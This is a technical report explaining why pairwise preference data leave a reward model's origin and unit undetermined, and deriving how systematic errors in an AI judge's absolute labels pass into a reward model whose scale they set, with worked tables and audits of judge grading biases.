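# How an AI Judge's Errors Pass into a Reward Model Whose Scale It Sets

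## Why human comparisons leave the reward scale open

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to reflect human preferences and then use it in place of people, who could not grade every output that a language model produces during training. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects human preference data and fits a reward model to it, and finally adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

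The preference data usually consist of pairwise preferences, which are labels for which of two responses to the same prompt is better. An absolute label instead grades one response on its own, such as 7 out of 10 or "good". Comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable than numerical grades, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice. Even when annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, developers have often kept only which answer they preferred.

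Human comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good. People may agree that answer A is better than answer B when both are wrong and A is only less wrong. Comparisons therefore leave open the origin of the reward model's scores (the zero point) and, in some models, their unit (the size of one step), which together make up the scale. Recent methods set the scale using absolute labels from an AI judge, a language model or existing reward model that grades responses in place of people. The judge's consistent errors can then enter the reward.

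### The Bradley-Terry model has no zero point

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning a comparison is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that the better one wins 73% of the time. Now add any number C(x) to the score of every response to that prompt:

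[ r(x, y₁) + C(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + C(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change their difference, so the predicted preference stays the same. Scores of 102 and 101 give a 73% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of −50 and −51. Training doesn't determine the constant either, because it minimizes −log σ of the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

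More comparisons would not determine the level of a Bradley-Terry score, because even an infinite set is equally compatible with every choice of C(x). Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data from it would pin down its parameters, and the level fails this test. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies a weaker test to preferences, under which an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons should contain enough information to recover a reward that leads to the same behavior. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, group all rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt into one equivalence class and call the ambiguity a well-known under-specification. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

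The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, which leaves the scale far more open than a single unknown constant would. Chess ratings use the same kind of model, but a connected web of games links the players, so one constant covers the whole field. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that the graph of comparisons has to be strongly connected, and that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons link. Annotators of language models compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't link different prompts. A neural network still sets the scores for different prompts at some level relative to each other, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Those relative levels depend on how the network generalizes, and no comparison has checked them.

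The Bradley-Terry model's unit is set by convention. The model treats each response's quality as its score plus random noise of a fixed size. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the size of the annotators' noise as an explicit quantity and notes that the usual formulation sets it to 1. One unit is then the score gap at which the higher-scoring response wins 73% of comparisons. A score gap therefore measures agreement among raters at least as much as quality. It shrinks when raters split more evenly, whether because the two answers are close in quality or because people want different things.

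### The Gaussian reward model leaves the unit open as well

Some researchers want a model that can separate those two cases. A Gaussian reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation of quality for each response, so that an answer everyone finds middling can differ from an answer that half the raters love and half dislike. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give its preference probability, with r for the mean and s for the standard deviation:

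P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] / √[ s(x, y₁)² + s(x, y₂)² ] ).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Adding a constant to both means changes nothing, as before. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c also changes nothing, because c comes out of the numerator once and out of the square root once:

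c·[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] / ( c·√[ s(x, y₁)² + s(x, y₂)² ] ).

Suppose two answers have means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 2. The difference in means is 2 and the square root of the summed variances is 2.5. Their ratio is 0.8, and Φ(0.8) gives the first answer a 79% chance of winning. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 makes the ratio 20/25, which is still 0.8, so the chance is still 79%. Fang and colleagues prove both invariances for constants that hold across the whole dataset. The same algebra works if b and c vary by prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

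In Thurstone's original setting, a single noise level applies to everybody, and the open scale is harmless. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) simply sets the noise to 1. A developer could similarly hold the average standard deviation at 1. That would fix the numbers without tying them to any level of quality, and a predicted standard deviation of 2 would still have no meaning outside the model that produced it. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no quality labels per response, which they call anchors, and show that these fix both the origin and the unit of the reward model's scores. More generally, an anchor label is any absolute label used for this purpose.

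### When the scale matters

For some purposes none of this makes a difference. The table follows from the two formulas and from the way developers use the scores.

| Use of the score | Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt | Multiplying all scores by one positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt by mean score | No effect | No effect |
| Accepting every answer above a fixed score | Changes the result | Changes the result |
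| Ranking answers to different prompts in one list | Changes the result if the constant differs between prompts | No effect |
| Adding two rewards to choose among answers to one prompt | No effect | Changes the result if it applies to only one of the two |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model | No effect on the optimum | Changes the optimum |

Picking the answer with the highest mean score is safe because it uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. With a Gaussian model, though, a cautious developer might subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean to avoid divisive answers. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c², so which answer wins can depend on the unit.

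An acceptance threshold is the clearest example of a use that needs a scale. A central criticism of Bradley-Terry models in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is that their scores reflect only relative preference, which makes it hard to set a cutoff that separates good answers from bad ones. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried reusing cutoffs on new data. For each of six open reward models, they chose the score that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The same cutoffs kept 26 to 35% of the other half. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. HelpSteer2 has different responses and raters, and some of the increase may reflect better answers. Without a trusted origin for the scores, the cutoff alone cannot show how much.

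A developer who filters a large pool of answers and keeps the top share as training data is comparing answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the prompt-level part of the score contributes to this filtering. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score of a separate set of reference answers, which left every ranking within a prompt intact, and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. The subtraction lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Without it, the selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

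Three of those six models were trained only on pairwise preferences, yet their score levels for different prompts still carried some useful information. Comparisons leave the prompt constants free, but the constants that models learn by generalizing are not random, as a strong reading of the algebra would suggest they are. They still match human ratings poorly. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores but essentially none of the variation in the human ratings.

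The same study tests more cleanly what absolute labels add. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched small models on four human-rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version of the training loss included each prompt's average human rating, and another kept only the differences within the prompt. At the larger of the two model sizes, the version without the average was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%) but worse at filtering, and the answers it selected were rated 0.118 points lower. A regression on ratings penalizes any gap between the model's level for a prompt and the raters' level, so it pulls the free constant toward the level set by the raters, who in this experiment were people.

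The unit of a reward matters when rewards are added together. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 1 and 1.8. The sums are 3 and 2.8, so A wins. If the harmlessness scores are doubled, the sums become 4 and 4.6, and B wins. A Gaussian model trained on comparisons could double those scores and fit the data equally well, provided it also doubled their standard deviations. In Bradley-Terry models, the raters' noise sets the unit of each reward, so giving two rewards equal weight may not express equal concern for the two qualities.

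Adding raw scores has a further problem, which *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with two answers judged against reference responses on two qualities. One answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities. The other wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, though only the first answer is good on both. Wang and colleagues therefore apply a log-sigmoid function to each score before adding, so that gains above the reference count for less and less. Any such nonlinear function is sensitive to the unknown C(x), so they must first choose a zero point. For harmlessness, they use the score of a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers to each prompt and use the 85th percentile of their scores.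 This sets a zero without absolute labels, but "good" then means "better than the chosen reference", however good that reference is.

The last row of the table concerns the use for which most developers build reward models. To keep the language model from drifting into outputs that the reward model was never trained to score, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. They maximize

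average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the penalty weight. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The new model's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability π₀ times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Multiplying the reward by c does change the probabilities, because it has the same effect as dividing β by c. If the starting model finds two answers equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the trained model prefers the higher-reward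 answer by odds of 2.7 to 1. Doubling the rewards raises the odds to 7.4 to 1.

Tuning β by trial and error compensates for a reward multiplier that is the same for every prompt, but not for one that varies between prompts, because there is only one β. The equivalence also describes the optimum, which real training runs may not reach. Kruzhilov studied Direct Preference Optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. At a fixed learning rate, the distance from the starting model peaked at β = 0.002 and was lower at 0.01. At the smallest values the model hardly moved, because β also sets the size of each training step.

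### Why the absolute labels come from AI judges

Human grades could set the scale, and a few public datasets have them. HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has human ratings for two responses to each of about 10,000 training prompts. Fang and colleagues observe that preference datasets mostly hold comparisons and often lack quality labels for single responses. Collecting new human grades is expensive. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. If a grade costs about as much as a comparison, 50,000 graded responses would cost around $50,000 or more from people and under $500 from an AI judge.

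Judges supply the labels in a few ways. The simplest is to score the responses with an existing reward model. Another is to prompt a language model for a grade, say from 1 to 5. For open models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski computed this grade by weighting each digit by the probability the model gave it. For two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, they averaged ten sampled answers. Fang and colleagues also describe scoring a response on several qualities and combining the results in a weighted sum. Rubrics extend this by having a language model write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and a judge check the response against them.

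A developer then has to turn the grades into anchor labels. Fang and colleagues subtract the training set's average score and split the results at a low and a high quantile, which sorts the responses into roughly bad, normal and good. A "good" response is one that this judge scored high relative to the rest of this dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the same three grades to steer a model's ratings into the matching part of a fixed scale.

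### Random and systematic error

Each of these labels is a measurement, and the quantity it is meant to measure is called the true value. For a judge, the true value is usually the human reference label, which is the human grade the judge's label is meant to reproduce. The judge's label is an error-prone version of it.

Take a response with a human reference grade of 6 out of 10. A developer asks the judge for a grade five times and gets 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7. The scatter around 7 is random error, and the distance from 6 to 7 is systematic error, the part that does not average out over many labels. In symbols,

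judge's label = true value + b + e,

where b is the systematic part and e varies from label to label with an average of zero. If e has a standard deviation of 1, the average of a hundred independent labels carries a random error of about 0.1. It still carries all of b. The systematic part need not be the same for every response: a judge might add a point to everything, spread its grades too widely, or add a point only to long answers.

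Human labels have a lot of random error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of HelpSteer2's ratings, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between responses. One of their methods gives 0.48 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of three. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated preference data are the reverse. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and Lambert also lists biases that human annotators share, including a preference for long answers and flattery. A human label is therefore "true" only in the sense that the developer has chosen it as the target.

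Systematic error in the judge does more harm to the reward model's scale than to its ranking. If the judge puts two answers to one prompt in the wrong order, the human comparisons contradict it, and a model trained on both kinds of data gets conflicting signals. If the judge scores every answer to that prompt a point too high, the comparisons can't correct the error, because raising all the scores equally doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

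Two rates describe a judge's errors on yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity is the share of truly good responses that the judge labels good, and specificity is the share of truly bad responses that it labels bad. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 labels 100 good and 100 bad responses, it will label 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones as good. It therefore passes 60% of the set when it should pass 50%, and it would still pass 60% of a set a thousand times larger. A developer who knows both rates can calculate the true share of good responses, provided the rates are the same for all the groups or conditions being compared. If the rates differ, which statisticians call differential misclassification, a single correction won't work for all of them.

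## How a judge's error moves the reward: the derivation

The two-anchor method of Fang and colleagues gives the absolute labels an exact meaning, so we can calculate how a judge's departures from that meaning affect the reward model.

### Two labels fix the mean and the deviation

Fang and colleagues call the quality of a response its latent utility, which varies from rater to rater around the mean r with standard deviation s. They place two thresholds on this scale, a lower one τ₁ and a higher one τ₂, and the anchor labels record whether the utility reaches each of them. A response that reaches neither is roughly "bad", one that reaches only the lower is "normal", and one that reaches both is "good". The chances of reaching the thresholds are

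q₁ = Φ( (r − τ₁) / s ) and q₂ = Φ( (r − τ₂) / s ).

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and labels for some kind of response pass the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time. The inverse of Φ turns these shares into z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. The mean therefore lies one standard deviation above the lower threshold and one below the higher. Two standard deviations cover the distance of 2 between the thresholds, so s is 1 and r is 0. In general,

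s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

One threshold would not be enough, because a share of 84% above −1 fits both a mean of 0 with a deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 with a deviation of 2. The same arithmetic applies to survey questions about life satisfaction. According to *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019), in a model where the spread of answers varies between people, the shares choosing two of the answer categories identify the spread, even if the question offers more than three categories.

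The position of the thresholds affects how much the reward model can learn from the labels. If the two thresholds are very close, the second label nearly repeats the first, and if they are extreme, almost every response falls on the same side of each. For real data, Fang and colleagues use the 25th and 75th percentiles of the judge's scores.

They then train on comparisons and anchors together, minimizing

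L = L_pref + λ·L_anc.

L_pref is the average penalty for giving low probability to the raters' preferences, where the target is the share of raters who preferred each answer. L_anc is the average of −log π over the anchor-labeled responses, where π is the probability the model gives to the response's labeled class: 1 − q₁ for bad, q₁ − q₂ for normal and q₂ for good. The weight λ sets how much the anchors count, and is 0.1 in the experiments with language models.

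Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), the error in the mean plus the error in the logarithm of the standard deviation is at most

C · [ √(1 + 1/λ) · K^(−α/d) + (1/λ) · √((K + t)/n_pref) + √((K + t)/n_anc) ].

Each error is a root-mean-square average over responses, and C is a constant. The K^(−α/d) term is the error from approximating the true functions, which have smoothness α and depend on d features, with K building blocks. The other two terms are sampling error from n_pref comparisons and n_anc anchor-labeled responses. With the best choice of K, the error falls in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. For a smoothness of 2 and four features, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the error requires 16 times as much data. Language models have thousands of features, and the theorem treats them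 as fixed although training changes them. The theorem is more useful as a proof that the method can find the right answer than as a guide to how much data it needs.

### The theorem's premise

The theorem depends on how the anchor labels arise. Fang and colleagues define each label as a record of whether U(x, y), the same latent utility that produces the human preferences, reaches a threshold. An anchor label is then like a randomly chosen rater's answer to the question "Is this response at least this good?" Human graders drawn from the same population as the people who made the comparisons could plausibly supply such labels. An AI judge has its own mean r_J and deviation s_J for each response, and the method does not ensure that they equal the human ones.

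The proof relies heavily on the premise. It uses only the curvature of the anchor loss to show that no values other than the true mean and deviation minimize the joint loss. The only fact it uses about the comparisons is that no other values give a lower comparison loss than the true ones. If a judge writes the labels, the same argument shows that the anchor loss has its minimum at r_J and s_J.

Training on both kinds of data then leads to a compromise. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) proves, for a general class of models, that as both samples grow the estimate converges to the point that minimizes the weighted mix of the two expected losses. Econometricians call such a point a "pseudo-true value". *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM* (Kline, 2026) describes how an estimator built on conditions that are wrong by a fixed amount converges to a pseudo-true value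 that depends on the weights given to the conditions, and here the weight is λ.

More anchor labels therefore bring the estimate closer to the wrong target, and that target depends on which judge the developer picked. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge sampled at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Repeated sampling can average out a judge's disagreement with itself, but not its disagreement with other judges or with people.

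### Working the errors through

The closed-form solution makes it possible to calculate what the anchors alone would teach a model. The table uses thresholds of −1 and 1.

| What the judge does | True mean and deviation | Correct shares reaching −1 and 1 | Shares in the judge's labels | Learned mean and deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to a long answer | 0 and 1 | 84.1%, 15.9% | 93.3%, 30.9% | 0.50 and 1.00 |
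| Spreads its grades 1.5 times too widely | 1 and 1 | 97.7%, 50.0% | 95.2%, 63.1% | 1.50 and 1.50 |
| Requires 1.5 instead of 1 for "good" | 0 and 1 | 84.1%, 15.9% | 84.1%, 6.7% | −0.20 and 0.80 |
| Changes 20% of the classes at random | 0 and 1 | 84.1%, 15.9% | 78.9%, 21.1% | 0.00 and 1.25 |
| Changes 20% of the classes at random | 1 and 1 | 97.7%, 50.0% | 88.4%, 45.0% | 0.81 and 1.51 |
| Changes 20% of the classes at random | 2 and 1 | 99.9%, 84.1% | 89.9%, 68.9% | 2.26 and 2.55 |

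A judge that adds 0.5 to long answers raises their learned mean by exactly 0.5 and leaves the deviation unchanged. A judge can easily make such an error. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, judges grade six qualities from 1 to 10, and completeness has a weight of 0.20 in the total, so overrating the completeness of long answers by 2.5 points adds 0.5.

The method removes any error that is the same for every answer, because it subtracts the average score over the training set before setting the thresholds. If the judge adds 0.5 to every score, the subtraction cancels it. But if half of all answers are long and the judge adds 0.5 only to those, the average rises by 0.25. After the subtraction, long answers are 0.25 too high and short ones 0.25 too low, so the error still favors long answers by 0.5.

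A judge whose bar for "good" is too strict gets only one threshold wrong, but the model learns both the wrong mean and the wrong standard deviation. Fewer responses than expected reach the upper threshold, and the model can fit this only with a lower mean and a smaller standard deviation.

Random relabeling changes each label, with probability 20%, to one of the other two classes with equal chance. Fang and colleagues corrupted anchors the same way in a simulation. A class with true share p then has a share of 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.7p. For a response with a mean of 1 and a deviation of 1, the true shares of bad, normal and good are 2.3%, 47.7% and 50%, and relabeling changes them to 11.6%, 43.4% and 45%. So 88.4% of labels are above the lower threshold and 45% are above the higher one, which gives z₁ = 1.196 and z₂ = −0.126. The deviation becomes 2/1.321, about 1.51, and the mean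 becomes −1 + 1.51 × 1.196, about 0.81.

Even purely random error biases the result, and collecting more labels doesn't help because the shares would still be wrong. Averaging works for numerical grades because errors above and below the true value cancel. Changing classes at random instead moves all three shares toward one third, so the errors don't cancel. The direction of the bias also varies. Relabeling lowers a true mean of 1 but raises a true mean of 2, because an excellent response then gets so many "bad" labels that the model can fit them only with a very wide spread.

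The effect of the randomness depends on where it enters. If the judge's numerical score varies randomly around the right value before the threshold is applied, the variances add and the mean stays correct. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 raises a standard deviation of 1 to √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. In both cases the response looks more divisive than it is, and a developer who avoids divisive answers will penalize it for the judge's noise.

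### What the deviation means when the judge never varies

In the theory, anchor labels vary because raters differ. The two language-model judges in the experiments, however, ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable word instead of choosing partly by chance. Each judge therefore gives a response one fixed score and one fixed label.

The closed form breaks down for a single response. If the judge would label the response "normal" every time, q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0, and the best-fitting deviation is zero. But a reward model gives similar predictions for responses with similar features, so it has to fit the labels of a whole group together. Suppose the judge's fixed scores for such a group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Then 98.5% of the labels pass the lower threshold and 12.2% pass the higher one, and the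 formulas recover the mean and standard deviation exactly. The reward model would learn a deviation of 0.6 from the anchors whether the human raters agreed perfectly about every response in the group or were deeply split, because this number measures how much the judge's scores vary among responses that the model treats as alike.

Sampling the judge at a higher temperature would make its scores for each response vary, but not necessarily by the right amount. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored 30 prompt-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose with temperature from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01, while the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true ranking stayed at about 0.88. A developer could therefore choose almost any spread by changing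 a setting unrelated to the raters.

The comparisons contain information about how much human raters disagree, because the training targets are the shares of raters who preferred each answer. Whether this information can correct the deviation depends on how the two parts of the loss interact.

### How much of the error gets through

The following derivation is original to this report. It starts from the joint loss and determines where the minimum moves when a judge has written the anchors.

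Collect all the means and deviations, or the network parameters that produce them, in one list of numbers. Let δ be the difference between the values that training finds and the true human values, and let d be the difference between the judge's values and the true human values. With unlimited data, the preference loss is lowest at δ = 0 and the anchor loss at δ = d. Close to its minimum, any smooth loss looks like a bowl, so

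L_pref ≈ constant + ½ δᵀPδ,

L_anc ≈ constant + ½ (δ − d)ᵀA(δ − d).

P and A are curvature matrices, which describe how steeply each loss rises in each direction. At the minimum of the joint loss the slope is zero:

Pδ + λA(δ − d) = 0,

and therefore

**δ = (P + λA)⁻¹ λA d.**

With only one parameter, this would reduce to δ = d·λA/(P + λA). If P = A = 1 and λ = 0.1, about 9% of the judge's error would reach the reward, and if P were 0, all of it would.

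The same happens with many parameters. Suppose the judge's error d lies in a direction that the comparisons do not constrain, so that Pd = 0. Then (P + λA)d = λAd, and the formula gives δ = d, so the whole error reaches the reward for any positive λ. In directions that the comparisons do constrain, there are error patterns v that satisfy Pv = κAv for some number κ. The fraction of such an error that reaches the reward is λ/(κ + λ), which is small when the comparisons are much more informative than the weighted anchors. Any error is a sum of such patterns, each multiplied by its own fraction.

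The bowl is an approximation that works for small errors, but full pass-through can be shown without it. If the judge's means for a prompt are c·r + b and its deviations are c·s, with c positive, the judge's values predict every comparison on that prompt as well as the true ones do. Both losses then reach their lowest possible values at the judge's values, so an error of this form passes through in full, whatever its size.

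The closest precedent is in econometrics. Kline reviews the generalized method of moments, which estimates parameters by bringing a set of averages as close to zero as possible. If the true averages differ from zero by a small amount b, the estimate is biased by Λb. The sensitivity matrix Λ is built from curvature and weights in much the same way as (P + λA)⁻¹λA. The variance of the estimate doesn't change, so the usual standard errors would be just as small with a biased judge as with a perfect one.

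### An error can spread to answers the judge graded correctly

Take one long and one short answer to the same prompt, both with a true mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, and a judge that overrates the long one by 0.5. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the second derivatives of the losses give these curvatures for the two means:

P = 0.318 × [1, −1; −1, 1] and A = 0.369 × [1, 0; 0, 1].

The error of (0.5, 0) is the sum of a shared part, (0.25, 0.25), and an opposed part, (0.25, −0.25). Raising both answers' scores equally doesn't affect the comparison, so the shared part passes into the reward model in full. The opposed part changes the gap between the scores, and the comparisons reduce it.

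| λ | Error in the long answer's mean | Error in the short answer's mean | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.236 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.158 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.426 |

At λ = 0.1, only about 5% of the error in the gap remains, so the ranking is nearly safe. But the short answer's reward rises by 0.236, even though the judge graded it correctly. The human comparisons imply that the two answers are equal and the judge's labels put their average at 0.25, so the model scores both near 0.25. A smaller λ leaves less error in the gap and spreads the error more evenly between the two answers, but the average is wrong by 0.25 in every row.

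Subtracting the average judge score removes this shared part if every prompt has one long and one short answer. But some prompts attract two long answers and others two short ones. If half of all answers are long, the subtraction leaves prompts with two long answers 0.25 too high and prompts with two short answers 0.25 too low. Comparing answers within a prompt doesn't reveal this error. A developer who filters answers across prompts would then favor questions that invite long answers.

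A natural response to an unreliable judge is to lower λ. According to *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018), the best weights for an estimator put less weight on conditions that may be further from true. Lowering λ helps with errors in the gap, but it can't help where the anchors are the only source of information, and one error term in the convergence theorem grows in proportion to 1/λ. In the two-anchor method, the judge takes the place of the prior distribution in Bayesian statistics. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains that when data identify only a region of possible values, the prior determines everything inside that region.

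The developer would also get no warning. When the judge's error is a shift or a stretch within each prompt, the trained model can fit both the human comparisons and the judge's labels perfectly, and held-out comparisons don't reveal the error either. In their simulations, Fang and colleagues chose λ from 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 by the preference loss on validation data, which does not change when the scores for a prompt move up or down together. The standard econometric test for wrong conditions has the same limit, because it detects conditions that contradict each other. Kline notes that the test generally becomes more powerful with more data when the error is fixed, but here the comparisons and the anchors can contradict each other only about things that both measure.

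### One equation for four unknowns

The comparisons leave each prompt with its own undetermined origin and, in a Gaussian model, its own undetermined unit. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the same limit for taste tests, where two studies that compare different drinks cannot be combined unless at least one drink appears in both, though they might be if they used absolute ratings.

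For two responses to one prompt, the unknowns are two means and two deviations. Even if enough raters voted to reveal the preference probability exactly, the data would supply a single equation:

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) = z.

That leaves three quantities free: the origin, the unit, and how the disagreement is split between the two answers. In the earlier example, the gap between the means was 2 and the root was 2.5. Deviations of 1.5 and 2 gave that root, but so would 2 and 1.5, or 0.7 and 2.4. The comparison shows the total disagreement but not how much comes from each answer, so the anchors set the split, and a judge's error about it also passes in full into the reward.

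More responses per prompt help with the third quantity. They never fix the other two.

| Responses to one prompt | Pairs, each giving one equation | Means and deviations | Unknowns after choosing an origin and a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 16 | 14 |

The number of equations first equals the number of unknowns at four responses, although this doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Of the four datasets that Fang and colleagues use, three store two responses per example. The fourth, PersonalLLM, has about eight per prompt, but its "raters" are ten reward models. Asking people to rank many answers doesn't determine the origin either. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of any length.

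The count is also optimistic because the equation above assumes that a rater's opinions of two answers are independent, whereas someone who dislikes long answers will mark down both if both are long. Allowing for correlation leaves more of the model undetermined. Cattelan shows that three items with variances of 1, 1 and 1 and no correlation produce the same comparisons as three items with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and some correlation. In such a model, no number of comparisons could show whether the second item is more divisive than the first.

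A dataset of 10,000 prompts with two responses each has 40,000 unknowns and 10,000 equations. A neural network's shared parameters tie many of these unknowns together. If we assumed that the network's score depended only on features of the response, such as its tone, the network could not raise the scores of all answers to one prompt without affecting answers to other prompts. That assumption would remove some of the open directions. But a network flexible enough to recognize the prompt can still give each kind of prompt its own score level.

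Absolute labels can also set that level wrongly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with each prompt's average human rating, without it, and with the average rating of another prompt instead. At the larger model size, people rated the answers selected with correct averages 0.111 points higher than those selected with another prompt's average, close to the 0.118-point advantage over those selected without averages. At the smaller size, the differences were 0.122 and 0.095 points.

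Wrong levels were thus about as bad as no levels. But scrambled averages are an unusually harmless error, because they are unrelated to the prompt's text and a network cannot predict them for new prompts. If a judge instead scores every answer to a medical question one point too high, the network can learn this error from the prompt and apply it to new medical questions.

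## What audits find in AI judges' absolute scores

Researchers audit judges in two main ways. Some compare a judge's scores with people's scores for the same responses. Others keep the response fixed, vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the rubric, and check whether the score changes.

How such an error affects a reward depends partly on how the developer turns scores into anchor labels. If the developer uses a fixed cutoff, such as "4 or more out of 5 is good", a judge that adds half a point to every score moves the reward's origin. The percentile cutoffs that Fang and colleagues use cancel both a uniform shift and a uniform stretch, but they don't protect against errors that differ between kinds of responses, or against a judge that gives many responses the same score.

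### The grading range

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges grade the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from sentence similarity to open-ended chat. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the shorter scales were not coarser. The researchers measured agreement between the average human grade and the average judge grade with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which reaches 1 only if the two sets of grades are identical.

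| Range | ICC between people and judges | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-5 range did best overall, by a small margin. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the ICC was higher for 0-10 (0.570) than for 0-5 (0.517). Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so the results for single benchmarks are weak evidence.

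The same study also compared each judge's own scores across the three grading ranges. If changing the range only relabeled the grades, these scores would agree almost perfectly after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), averaged about 0.94 or higher for sentence similarity and toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where it was 0.48 for the smallest judge, Mistral 7B. Some of the disagreement is random error, because the judges ran at temperature 1. The ICC falls if the zero point shifts, the size of a unit changes or the responses change order, so these figures don't show which part of a reward a different range would distort.

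### Rubrics and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the grading instructions but not the responses in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Five judges graded responses from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. On BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 responses, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's grades and 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Counting unchanged grades as zero, the average shifts were 0.29 and 0.53 points. Replacing the digits with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's grades and 31% of Qwen3-8B's. Adding a reference answer and stating that it deserved a 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's grades, with an average shift of 0.56 points, also counting unchanged grades as zero.

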